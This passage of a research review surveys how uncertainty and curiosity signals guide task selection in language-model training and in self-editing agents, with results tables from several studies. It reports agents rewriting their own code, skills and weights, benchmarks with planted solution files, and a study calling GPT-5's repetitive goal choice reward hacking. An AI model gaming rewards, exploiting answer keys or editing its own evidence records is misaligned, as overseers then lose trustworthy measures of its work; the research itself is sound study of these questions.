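| 1 of 2 | 15% |
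| 8 of 10 | 5% |
| 0 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 50 of 100 | 69% |

A posterior-variance rule would rank the task with a hundred attempts last. The target rule ranks it far ahead of the others, because its success rate is almost certainly close to 0.5. The actual systems select the draws closest to the target, not every draw within a fixed distance, but they are also more likely to pick this task.

Posterior uncertainty makes a task more likely to be selected only if its estimated success rate is away from the target. With an estimate of 0.2, the chance of a draw near the target is about 0.7% at an effective sample size of 20 and practically zero at 160. Uncertainty occasionally brings back tasks that once looked too hard or too easy, which is useful while the model is improving, but it doesn't direct the model to the tasks with the least evidence.

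### How well BOTS works

Shen and colleagues tested BOTS on mathematics, code and logic with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their main measure is the number of training steps a method needs to reach random selection's best score, divided by the number random selection needed. A value of 0.72 means 28% fewer steps.

The table compares BOTS with three other methods. "Predictions only" relies almost entirely on the reference models and does no random sampling. "MoPPS settings" uses only actual results and never discounts them. "Easy to hard" follows a fixed order. The last column divides the best score with BOTS by the best score with random selection over the full run.

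| Model and domain | BOTS | Predictions only | MoPPS settings | Easy to hard | Best score with BOTS, relative to random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 1.5B, code | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.09 | never | 1.03 |
| 1.5B, logic | 1.05 | never | never | never | 1.00 |
| 7B, mathematics | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| 7B, code | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.84 | never | 1.00 |
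| 7B, logic | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

BOTS was faster than random selection in four of the six cases and slightly slower in the other two. In mathematics, it also ended with a score 4% to 5% higher. The predictions-only method was much faster than BOTS on code with the larger model. On code with the smaller model and on mathematics with both models, it was either nearly as fast as BOTS or faster.

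The most impressive figure, 0.50 for logic with the 7B model, is also the least reliable. BOTS reached random selection's best combined score in half the steps but never clearly exceeded it. On the two separate logic benchmarks, BOTS needed 0.89 times as many steps as random selection on one and never reached random selection's best score on the other. The measure is sensitive to small fluctuations because it depends on the first step at which a method reaches a particular score.

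The weak result for the MoPPS settings in mathematics is probably due to the size of the task collection. The original MoPPS experiment with the 1.5B model had about 92,000 selections from 7,500 problems, or roughly 12 per problem. The BOTS experiment had less than one selection for every two problems, so most posteriors never received any actual results. The logic results only partly fit this explanation. With about ten selections per task, the 7B model needed 69% as many steps as it did with random selection, but the 1.5B model, with about five per task, never caught up with random selection.

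More detailed mathematics tests with the 1.5B model also support using predictions. With ρ = 0, BOTS selected tasks almost at random early in training and never reached the baseline's best combined score. With ρ = 1, it started quickly but needed 0.99 times as much training as the baseline to reach that score. With values from 0.05 to 0.2, it needed only 0.64 to 0.72 times as much. Discounting also mattered, since BOTS never reached that score when it kept all old evidence or when it discarded all of it at each step. These results don't isolate the value of uncertainty, because d and ρ change both the estimates and the width of the posteriors.

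BOTS also did slightly better per training step than Dynamic Sampling, even though Dynamic Sampling trains only on tasks that the model solves in some attempts and fails in others. This is probably because Dynamic Sampling treats a task with one success in 16 attempts the same as a task with eight. Each Dynamic Sampling step also took about 2.5 times as long as a BOTS step. Task selection took at most 0.2% of training time in BOTS.

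### Turning off the uncertainty

An appendix to *BOTS* contains the most direct test of whether the uncertainty itself helps. Shen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics using two versions of the system, both with the recommended settings. One version drew a random success rate from each posterior as usual, and the other used the posterior mean. Both kept the same kind of records, but only the first let the width of a posterior influence selection.

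| Measure, relative to random selection | Random draws | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps to half the baseline's improvement | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Steps to three quarters of it | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Steps to the baseline's best score | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Best score halfway through training | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Best score over the full run | 1.05 | 1.07 |

The first of these columns shows 0.64 instead of the 0.72 in the main results, partly because the appendix combines two benchmarks instead of three. The version with random draws reached the baseline's best score sooner, but the version without them reached the halfway point sooner and ended slightly higher. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference in benchmark performance. They still recommend random draws because the share of selected tasks with mixed results fluctuated less over time with them, although using the mean raised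 that share faster at first.

This suggests the posterior mean provided most of the benefit. However, the test covered only one model and one domain, and using the mean doesn't remove all exploration. The uniform prior has a mean of 0.5, which is the target, so an untried task starts with the best possible score. Discounting also pulls the estimates for neglected tasks back towards the prior. With a different prior or target, random draws might matter more.

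### Related tasks and learning progress

A system can also learn about one task from actual results on similar ones. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) groups tasks into a tree using the language model's internal representations. Broad branches split into smaller clusters until there are no clear subgroups, and the leaves are individual tasks. The reasoning is that tasks with similar representations probably require similar skills.

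Bayesian Manifold Curriculum estimates how much the rewards vary across attempts at a task, rather than keeping a posterior over the success rate. For rewards of 0 and 1, this variation is highest at a success rate of 0.5. To choose a task, the method starts at the root of the tree, draws a value from its belief distribution for each branch and follows the branch with the highest draw. It repeats this until it reaches a single task, and makes a separate descent for each place in the batch. If two regions look equally useful, the descents will tend to spread across both.

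Because the method chooses the branch with the highest draw, uncertainty can help a branch in a way that it doesn't in MoPPS or BOTS. Suppose one branch has an estimated value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has an estimate of 0.4. The method chooses the second branch about 8% of the time if its standard deviation is also 0.05, and 31% of the time if its standard deviation is 0.2. The method is still Thompson sampling, without a variance bonus, but it favors uncertain options more than a rule with a fixed target does.

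The method handles changes in the model by measuring surprise, the number of posterior standard deviations between the observed and expected values. It multiplies the weight of the old evidence by exp(−surprise²). A result that matches the estimate leaves the weight unchanged, while one that is three standard deviations away reduces it to about a hundredth of a percent of its previous value. The estimate then moves almost entirely to the new result, and the method adds uncertainty to the belief. BOTS, in contrast, discards the same share of old evidence whether or not the latest results are surprising. The method also has a term that adds uncertainty when the evidence is stale.

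McKenzie and colleagues conclude that selecting tasks by difficulty alone is not enough for good results on later tests. A selector can find tasks with mixed results but cover only a narrow range of problems, or a wide range mostly unrelated to what the tests measure. They therefore add a version that favors regions of the tree related to a chosen goal. A posterior over success rates cannot identify these regions because it contains no information about which skills matter.

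MAGELLAN, which Loris Gaven and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses learning progress instead of a fixed target. Its language-model agent learns to predict its chance of success from the text of a goal. It compares the current prediction with that of an earlier version of the predictor, and practices more on goals where the two differ most. Because the predictions are based on the goal's text, progress on one goal can change the estimate for similar goals that the agent hasn't tried. In a simulated text environment with a large and changing set of goals, MAGELLAN was the only method tested that let the agent master all of them.

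Selecting tasks by learning progress should give low priority to the task with the broken verifier, because random results produce no lasting progress. MoPPS and BOTS would keep selecting that task. The MAGELLAN experiments support using learning progress, but they didn't test whether posterior variance would have worked as well.

### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

The methods above choose which tasks to attempt. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) instead change the reward for each attempt, using Curiosity-Driven Exploration to try to stop a model from settling too early on a few familiar ways of reasoning. They first tried to count how often the model had used similar reasoning by turning each response into a numerical summary and sorting the summaries into cells. Most responses landed in the same or neighboring cells, so the counts could hardly distinguish them.

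They then tried two other signals. The first is based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a response is according to the model that wrote it. For a response with reward r, the new reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, a × surprise),

where surprise is the average negative log probability of each token, the units of text that the model produces. The constants ω and a scale the bonus, and κ limits it to a fraction of the original reward.

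Suppose ω = 1, a = 1 and κ = 2, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer with a surprise of 0.2 receives 1.2, and one with a surprise of 0.8 reaches the limit and receives 1.5. Wrong answers with the same surprise values receive −0.8 and −0.5. Surprising correct answers therefore receive the highest rewards, and confident mistakes the lowest. If wrong answers have a reward of 0, the limit is also 0 and confident mistakes receive no extra penalty.

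This bonus measures how unlikely a response is, not how little the agent knows about its success rate, so it is only loosely related to posterior variance. Amayuelas and colleagues would not count it as curiosity. Combined with GRPO, it could also teach the model to avoid correct answers merely because they are familiar. Suppose all 16 answers are correct, and the more familiar half receive a reward of 1.2 and the rest 1.5. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages become −1 and +1, as far apart as those of failures and successes in an evenly split group. CDE reduces ω during training, but GRPO's division cancels the reduction in such a group unless the bonus is almost zero.

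The second signal is strictly a variance bonus, though an approximate one. CDE adds several outputs to the critic, the part of a PPO system that predicts the reward still to come. Each output trains on a different random selection of the data, and the bonus is their standard deviation. Dai and colleagues prove that in a linear model of the environment, this standard deviation approaches a known count-based bonus. In the simplest case, where each pair of situation and action has its own entry, that bonus is close to 1/√n, as in MBIE-EB.

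A language model doesn't satisfy the assumptions of this proof, and the critic's outputs share most of their network, so they can make the same mistakes. CDE adds the bonus to the advantage and limits it to a fraction of the advantage's size, so the bonus is zero wherever the estimated advantage is zero, however much the critic's outputs disagree. This limit keeps the bonus from overriding the original objective, but it also prevents the bonus from guiding the model when there is no other signal.

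Dai and colleagues report a gain of about three percentage points over ordinary GRPO and PPO on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematics students. That is about one question out of the 30 in each year's test set. They also found that a model trained with ordinary GRPO gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and that the perplexity bonus reduced this.

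## How do agents that rewrite their own skills or code use such signals?

Some agents improve without training the underlying language model. They rewrite their own code or their skills, which are written instructions and scripts they reuse across tasks. These systems mostly use uncertainty, or a simple count in its place, to decide which version of the agent to modify or what to do with a skill. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of a variance bonus on the choice of tasks.

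### What an edit does to old evidence

An agent that edits itself repeats six steps:

1. Read the evidence record.
2. Choose a task.
3. Attempt it.
4. Have the verifier check the result.
5. Revise a skill or some code.
6. Decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

BOTS discards a fixed share of its evidence at every training step, because training keeps changing the model. A self-editing agent changes at known moments and often in one known place, so it can discount only the records that an edit affects. (If it can also edit the record itself, that creates a separate problem.)

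Suppose an agent always chooses the task with the largest posterior variance. It has succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at an email task, none of 10 at a spreadsheet task and 50 of 100 at a scheduling task. It then rewrites its spreadsheet skill and halves the weight of the ten failures, because the old version produced them. They now count as five failures, so with a uniform prior the posterior changes from Beta(1, 11) to Beta(1, 6). The table gives the variances, and its last column covers an edit to code that all three tasks share.

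| Task | Before the edit | Spreadsheet skill edited | Shared code edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email, 8 of 10 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0255 |
| Spreadsheet, 0 of 10 | 0.0059 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 |
| Scheduling, 50 of 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0047 |

The agent would have chosen the email task next, but after the edit to the spreadsheet skill, it narrowly chooses the spreadsheet task. If that attempt succeeds, the variance rises to 0.0208 and the agent stays with the task. If it fails, the variance drops to 0.0122 and the agent goes back to email. Discounting therefore gives the new skill a trial that the ten old failures would have prevented. An edit to shared code widens all three posteriors but leaves their order unchanged, so the email task stays first.

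The result changes if the agent halves the Beta parameters themselves, including the prior. The spreadsheet posterior then becomes Beta(0.5, 5.5), with a variance of 0.0109, so the email task stays in first place and the agent gets to the new skill later.

Halving the weight of the old failures is also only a guess about how much the edit changed the skill. If the new version succeeds in eight of its next ten attempts, its estimated success rate is 0.41 with the old failures at full weight, as calculated earlier, 0.53 with them at half weight, and 0.75 without them. But if the edit made no difference, discarding the failures would throw away ten useful results.

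Some designs make the right discount even harder to choose. Live-SWE-Agent, which Ren and colleagues describe, changes its own tools while running, so one record can mix results from several versions. The verifier can change too. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer agent together with the coding agent, so grades from earlier and later reviewers may not be comparable.

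### Choosing which version to modify

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so practical systems test each change instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent (DGM) that keeps an archive of its versions. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

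A version's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its test score and inversely proportional to its number of children, and every version keeps some chance. Like the count bonuses described earlier, the child count favors versions that the system has rarely modified. It is not a posterior, and it doesn't measure how much evidence supports a score, which varies widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real Python programming problems, a new version first gets 10 tasks, then 50 more if it passes, and another 140 only if it is among the two best.

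After 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest version, so one bad edit hampered every later version. Both did worse than the full system. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their parents, which a system that kept only improvements would have discarded. This supports keeping an archive, but neither ablation changed the rule for choosing parents, so it is unknown whether using the child count helps.

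A version's current score may also be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a system, HGM, that pools the results of a version and all its descendants, a group called a clade. Suppose each version attempts 20 tasks. Version A solves 12, but its two children solve only 6 each. Version B solves 8, and its two children solve 14 each. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has 24 successes in 60 attempts and B's has 36.

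HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose a parent. It draws a value for each version from

Beta(τ(1 + clade successes), τ(1 + clade failures))

and modifies the version with the highest draw. At the start of a run τ is 1, and in a choice between A and B the system would pick B about 99% of the time. The factor τ equals the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget is left. The standard deviation for each clade then shrinks from 0.062 to 0.020, although no new evidence has arrived. HGM deliberately ignores more of its uncertainty as the run nears its end, because there is little time left to use what it learns.

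The clade posterior is also narrower than the evidence justifies, because it treats 60 results from three different programs as 60 attempts with one success rate. Even if the average success rate were known exactly, the potential of the next modification would still be uncertain.

HGM makes a second kind of draw, based on each version's own results, to decide which version to test next. It tests one task at a time, so it can quickly stop testing a version that keeps failing. It creates a new version whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 versions, whereas testing every version on 60 tasks would allow only 13.

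At the end of a run, uncertainty counts against a version. HGM returns the version with the highest value at a chosen percentile of its posterior. If the reported setting of 1 means the first percentile, a version with 36 successes in 60 attempts scores about 0.45, while one with four successes in four attempts scores 0.40. Earlier in the run, having so few attempts would have made the second version attractive to test.

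Wang and colleagues compared HGM with DGM and with SICA, a system that always modifies the best version so far. All three started from the same agent and had 800 tests. The Polyglot benchmark covers several programming languages, and the percentages reported for it are consistent with a set of 59 tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench tasks solved, of 60 | Polyglot tasks solved, of 59 | CPU-hours, SWE-bench | CPU-hours, Polyglot |
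| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 24 | 12 | | |
| SICA | 30 | 15 | did not finish | 572 |
| DGM | 32 | 16 | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 34 | 18 | 517 | 347 |

HGM's lead over DGM is two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be due to chance. The saving in computing time is much larger, but much of it probably comes from HGM running tests and modifications in parallel.

The evidence for pooling is stronger than the evidence for the sampling rule. On SWE-bench, the pooled success rate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best score among a version's descendants, compared with 0.44 for SICA's measure and 0.28 for DGM's. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the version's own results and the branch containing its best descendant. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without that weighting, HGM's advantage is small on SWE-bench (0.51,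 against 0.44 and 0.41), but it is large on Polyglot with or without it. HGM differs from SICA and DGM in its estimates, random draws and scheduling, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the draws contribute.

Running tests in parallel also makes a new version's early results look too good, because easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many versions succeed on their first ten completed tasks and then decline, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks. A Beta posterior doesn't correct for this because it treats the first ten results as a fair sample.

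### Deciding what to do with a skill

In Bayesian-Agent, the system of Wu and colleagues, the evidence record decides how to revise each skill. The system checks these conditions in order and takes the first action that applies:

| Condition | Action |
| --- | --- |
| No results yet | Explore |
| At least three failures and estimated success below 0.45 | Retire |
| The same kind of failure at least twice | Patch |
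| At least four results from at least three contexts | Split |
| At least three results and estimated success of 0.72 or more | Compress |
| Anything else | Explore |

A patch is a short instruction for the model. For example, after two database answers contained a transcript instead of a query, the system added a reminder to write exactly one executable statement.

The estimates include a uniform prior, which makes the system more cautious than one using raw success rates. But the rules ignore the width of the posterior, so a skill with no successes in three attempts and one with ten in 25 both qualify for retirement, although their posterior standard deviations are 0.16 and 0.09. In one mode, the agent works through every task in a fixed list, and in the other it retries the tasks it has failed, so "explore" doesn't send it to a particular task either.

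Wu and colleagues tested the prior's contribution on 40 financial tasks from RealFin-Bench, using a control that replaced the Bayesian estimate with the raw success rate. The table also includes their results for agents that did not revise their skills. "Native" is Wu and colleagues' own software for running the agent, and GenericAgent is a separate system they use as a baseline. Flash and Pro are two DeepSeek V4 models.

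| Software and model | No skill revision | Raw success rate | Bayesian estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native, Flash | 25 | 15 | 28 |
| Native, Pro | 26 | 18 | 28 |
| GenericAgent, Flash | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| GenericAgent, Pro | 24 | 23 | 26 |

Most of each gap on the native software, 13 tasks in one case and 10 in the other, comes from the control's poor performance. The control did far worse than an agent that never revised its skills, while the Bayesian version beat that agent by only two or three tasks. The control's runs often ended without the required output file or crashed on blank data. The Bayesian version kept instructions that prevented these errors, but it used more than twice as many tokens. The choice of estimate can therefore matter a great deal for a fragile system, but this result gives little evidence about the value of measuring uncertainty.

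Retrying failed tasks produced larger gains. With GenericAgent and the Flash model, the number of successes rose from 18 to 26. Earlier successes stayed in the count, so it could not fall. If each of the 22 failed tasks had a 36% chance of success on a second attempt, repetition alone would produce the same gain on average. Wu and colleagues don't report a control that retries the failed tasks without revising any skills.

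### Choosing what to practice

GenericAgent itself comes closer to choosing tasks by lack of evidence. When idle, it can plan its own practice. It gives each candidate task four scores from 0 to 10 and adds them with these starting weights:

0.3 × breadth + 0.2 × depth + 0.3 × usefulness + 0.2 × novelty.

The language model estimates usefulness and novelty. Depth favors skills that the agent often uses. Breadth favors categories with few skills:

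breadth = 10 × max(0, 1 − skills in category / (average skills per category + 1)).

If categories average five skills, an empty category scores 10, one with three skills scores 5, and one with six or more scores 0. Breadth contributes at most three points to a total score of at most ten. The practice list must also cover at least four categories.

This formula counts skills and ignores attempts, so it rates a category with six untested skills as better covered than a category with one skill that has worked a thousand times. A posterior over success rates would reverse that ranking. GenericAgent also adjusts its weights according to later use. If a task scored above 8 but the agent uses the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the weight of the score that contributed most falls by 10%. This tests whether practice was useful, which posterior variance can't do, but there isn't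 yet enough long-term data to show that the adjustment works. GenericAgent's benchmark results measure the whole system, so they don't show whether the breadth score helps.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) lets the language model decide how to balance exploration and exploitation. The same model plays text-based games, rewrites the software that connects it to the games, and rewrites the strategy for making those changes. In each round, it picks an earlier version to build on and writes down its reason, the improvement it expects, and a result that would prove it wrong. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four sets of moderately difficult games, but not in NetHack, which was too hard for the model. Useful edits evidently don't require an explicit uncertainty score, although these gains don't show how well the model explores.

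None of these designs uses posterior variance directly to make the choice. The simulated agent of Chong and colleagues does, but it chooses which proposition to ask about and does not practice tasks or edit skills. A direct test of a variance bonus would give two copies of a self-editing agent the same tasks, budget, estimates and editing method, and let posterior variance affect the choice of task in only one.

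### Luck and task order

Such a test would need many runs, because the order in which results arrive affects a self-editing agent even though it doesn't affect a Beta posterior. An early failure can trigger a patch that affects every later attempt. Wu and colleagues checked for order effects by running the same tasks in a second order with the native software and the Flash model. On RealFin-Bench, the Bayesian version went from 28 successes to 27, while the version using raw rates stayed at 15. Over three benchmarks with 80 tasks in total, the Bayesian version went from 68 to 67, and the raw-rate version stayed at 53.

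This makes the large gap between the two versions more believable. But one new order can't show how much results normally vary, and equal totals can come from successes on different tasks. The test also didn't repeat the same order, so it can't separate the effect of order from chance.

If each of 40 tasks succeeds independently with probability 0.7, the number of successes in a run has a standard deviation of 2.9, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4.1. It would take about 17 runs of each system for a true advantage of two tasks to be twice its standard error. The real variation could be smaller, because some tasks are nearly always easy or hard, or larger, because a chance event early in a run can change the skills that the agent uses later.

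Task order also makes it harder to compare systems that select tasks differently. A variance rule changes the order, so it could beat a single fixed order only because that order was unlucky. A fair baseline would use several random orders. Starting every run with the same skills and an empty record would also prevent lessons from carrying over between runs.

### Testing an edit on unseen tasks

An agent that tries many edits and keeps the one with the best score tends to overestimate its improvement, because the winning score is partly luck. DGM's Polyglot results are consistent with this. Between the starting agent and the final one, the success rate rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

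Some of the improvement carries over to new tasks. The DGM agent developed on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, though the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. Wang and colleagues ran a longer HGM search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that were not among those 500. The starting agent solved 72 of the 207 and the final agent solved 83, one more than a leading human-designed agent using the same model.

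*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into the loop. Its agent, based on a 27-billion-parameter model, does household tasks in a text environment. Between stretches of work, the agent studies its own record, edits its weights without training and tests the edit. In the one session that led to a lasting change, the record showed that 1,366 of 4,418 steps had ended without an action because the model's reply reached its length limit. The agent found a direction in its internal activity associated with such replies and changed one part of its weights to make them less frequent.

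It then compared edited and unedited versions of itself in 13 tests, using the same practice tasks and random seeds for both. Even if an edit does nothing, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of 13 independent tests favors it by more than two standard errors, so the agent had to confirm the edit once on 256 practice tasks that it had not used in that session. The share of steps without an action fell by 6.3 percentage points, and the agent kept the edit. In another session, the agent completed more tasks in its small tests after an edit, but the reserved tasks did not confirm the improvement, so it withdrew the edit.

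Fan and colleagues measured the final effect on a third set of tasks not used for editing. With 48 new random seeds per task, the edited agent completed 45.2% of episodes, compared with 41.6% for the unedited one. The share of steps without an action fell from 45.9% to 39.5%, and the agent used about 8% fewer tokens. This is good evidence that the edit helped, but the paper's claim of continual, recursive self-improvement goes further than the results. The agent kept only one edit in four sessions, so the experiment doesn't show that one successful edit makes the next one easier.

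The agent chose this edit because of a common failure rather than a wide posterior. But the same paired tests could help an agent that uses posterior variance decide how much old evidence to keep. In the spreadsheet example, the agent could run the old and new skills on the same few files. If the results were similar, it could keep most of the old record. If the new skill did much better, it could discard the ten failures. The tests would use attempts that could go to other tasks, so they make most sense for edits that affect a large part of the record.

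## Do language-model agents seek information without an added signal?

Language-model agents sometimes explore well without an added curiosity signal, but not reliably. In one small game, one of five models learned nearly everything there was to learn, while three others mostly repeated one task. In other tests, agents often came across the answer to their problem but never opened it. None of these experiments tests a posterior-variance bonus, so they can only suggest where one might be needed.

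### Answers left unopened

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents act on useful information that they weren't looking for. For each task in three benchmarks, they placed a complete solution where the agent could find it. In Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and in SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents run errands through simulated apps, it was available through a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution.

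Each agent attempted every task ten times. The table gives average results for two models from 2025. A run counts as using the solution if the agent issued any command that referred to it, such as opening the file.

| Benchmark and model | Found the solution | Used it | Success without a solution present | Success with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
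| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| SWE-bench, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| SWE-bench, GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. That holds for five of the six rows in their table. The exception is GLM-4.7 on Terminal-Bench, which used the solution file in about 63% of the runs where it found one.

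Neither suspicion of a trap nor reluctance to cheat seems to explain why the agents left the file unused. The researchers had a language model classify the agents' reasoning after each unused discovery. It found no suspicion, and agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 5% of cases. On SWE-bench, they didn't mention the solution at all in over 96% of cases. Agents may not write down all their reasoning, and a model trained not to cheat might pass over an answer key without comment. But when the researchers renamed the Terminal-Bench file README.md, which doesn't sound like an answer key, gpt-oss-120b used it just as rarely (37.5%).

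The agent could often use the information when prompted. When a message at the moment of discovery asked gpt-oss-120b to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, its use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. Telling it to run the file raised use to 95% and success to 82%. More reasoning also helped, since the model used the file in only 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting.

Even the 37% depended on a prompt that told the agent to investigate every file it found. With a basic prompt, the figure was 23%. The stronger prompt also raised success on the ordinary benchmark from 40.0% to 44.5%. When Engländer and colleagues added a file editor to one version of the gpt-oss-120b agent, its success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 5.8% to 50.8%, but the share of discovered solutions that it used fell from about 18% to 9%. This result contradicts their more general argument that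 whatever increases curiosity improves performance.

Training can also narrow an agent's behavior. On AppWorld, a model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks succeeded more often on a single attempt than one fine-tuned on a broader range of terminal tasks (44% against 35%). But it used the planted solution less often and solved slightly fewer tasks over ten attempts. The researchers tried three ways of training agents to notice unexpected information, and none worked.

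A posterior over success rates wouldn't fix this problem. It can steer an agent toward a task with little evidence, but it doesn't affect which files the agent reads while working on that task.

### One potion, over and over

Choosing what to practice is closer to what a posterior-variance signal does. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times. The player tries to brew six potions, each by choosing two or four ingredients in the right order. The recipes are fixed but unknown to the player, and some give clues to others. After two practice attempts at each potion, the player chooses which potion to make in each of 144 further attempts. The player then takes a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones, whose recipes can be worked out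 from the others.

Variety in the table is the entropy of the choices, which is 0 if the player always picks the same potion and 1.79 if it picks all six equally often. The test column covers the original six potions.

| Player | Variety | Chose the same potion as last time | Success while learning | Success in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
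| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept making it. Its median test score was one in six, the score a player would get by knowing only one recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first potion on the list and was rarely correct. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, varied its choices but learned little.

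A variance rule would have interrupted GPT-5's routine. For example, a potion with two failures from practice followed by ten successes would have a Beta(11, 3) posterior, with a variance of 0.011. A potion with only the two practice failures would have a Beta(1, 3) posterior, with a variance of 0.038, so an agent following the rule would choose that one next. The agent would still have to decide which ingredients to try.

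Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's pattern as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a known way to get positive feedback. That description seems too strong, because the instructions are for a game about creating potions and don't include learning all the recipes as a goal. But most people explored, even though they had the same freedom, weren't warned about the test and got no extra pay for learning.

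GPT-5's minimal reasoning effort does not seem to explain its result, because when the researchers asked it to think step by step, its success while learning rose to 99% but its variety fell to 0.04. The same request raised Qwen3's variety to 0.73. GPT-5.4, a later model, used medium reasoning effort to play the version designed for people in a web browser, and its variety was still only 0.30. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the important exception, since it learned almost every recipe with no added signal. However, choosing among six clearly listed options is easy compared with choosing among the thousands of possible tasks a self-improving agent may have.

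### What would count as curiosity?

Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate their distinction between sampling and curiosity with an agent that is studying a new material. If it generates many hypotheses and tests them in an arbitrary order, it is only sampling. A curious agent would predict what each experiment should show under each hypothesis, run the most informative one, and use the result to choose the next. Their four basic conditions for curiosity, introduced earlier, each come with a test that doesn't require looking inside the model:

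| Condition | Proposed test |
| --- | --- |
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond. | Record a prediction before each action and score it against the result. |
| Its predictions improve during the current interaction. | Give it some observations, then compare its errors on new cases with those of a copy that didn't receive them. |
| It chooses actions for what they will teach it. | Offer actions of similar value to the task. See whether it prefers the more informative one, and whether the preference disappears without the curiosity signal. |
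| It keeps what it has learned. | Clear its context and check that its predictions stay accurate, then erase its stored memory too and check that they get worse. |

A model that explores without an added signal has no separate component to switch off, so researchers can't apply the second half of the third test unless they can find and disable the source of the preference. The first half would still be useful, but neither of the experiments above includes it.

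Amayuelas and colleagues' main criticism of existing methods is that many so-called curiosity signals measure variety in the model's own output. This is fair for CDE's perplexity bonus, but less so for its other bonus, which measures disagreement about future reward, because that reward comes from a verifier. They also exclude agents such as Voyager that store skills from past attempts. Voyager's memory changes how it acts, but Voyager doesn't choose actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.

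One reply is that agents with tools already investigate their environment, since they run commands and react to the results. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that interaction alone isn't learning, and cite the experiments with planted solutions as evidence. Those experiments only partly support their claim, because the agents did look for information they expected to need, and the tests never measured whether the agents' predictions improved.

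Another reply is that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model does learn from its environment. Amayuelas and colleagues object that these updates usually come after the episode, too late to guide the next action within it. This objection applies to an agent working on a single problem. In a self-improvement loop, the agent often has to decide which task to attempt next, and an update between episodes comes early enough to inform that decision. However, fine-tuning still doesn't give the agent a reason to choose an informative task.

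### Can in-context learning supply the signal?

The most substantial reply concerns in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as observations accumulate in its prompt, although its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet their first two conditions but deny that it meets the other two, because the model doesn't necessarily act to improve its predictions and loses the improvement when the observations leave its context. An agent could save notes to keep the improvement, but getting it to choose actions that improve its predictions is harder.

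Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tried to build the missing part. They trained a sequence model to predict the results of random experiments, froze it, and used its predictions to reward a separate policy that chose which experiments to run. Their new reward for an observation is

Σ [ln P(later observation | full history) − ln P(later observation | history without this one)],

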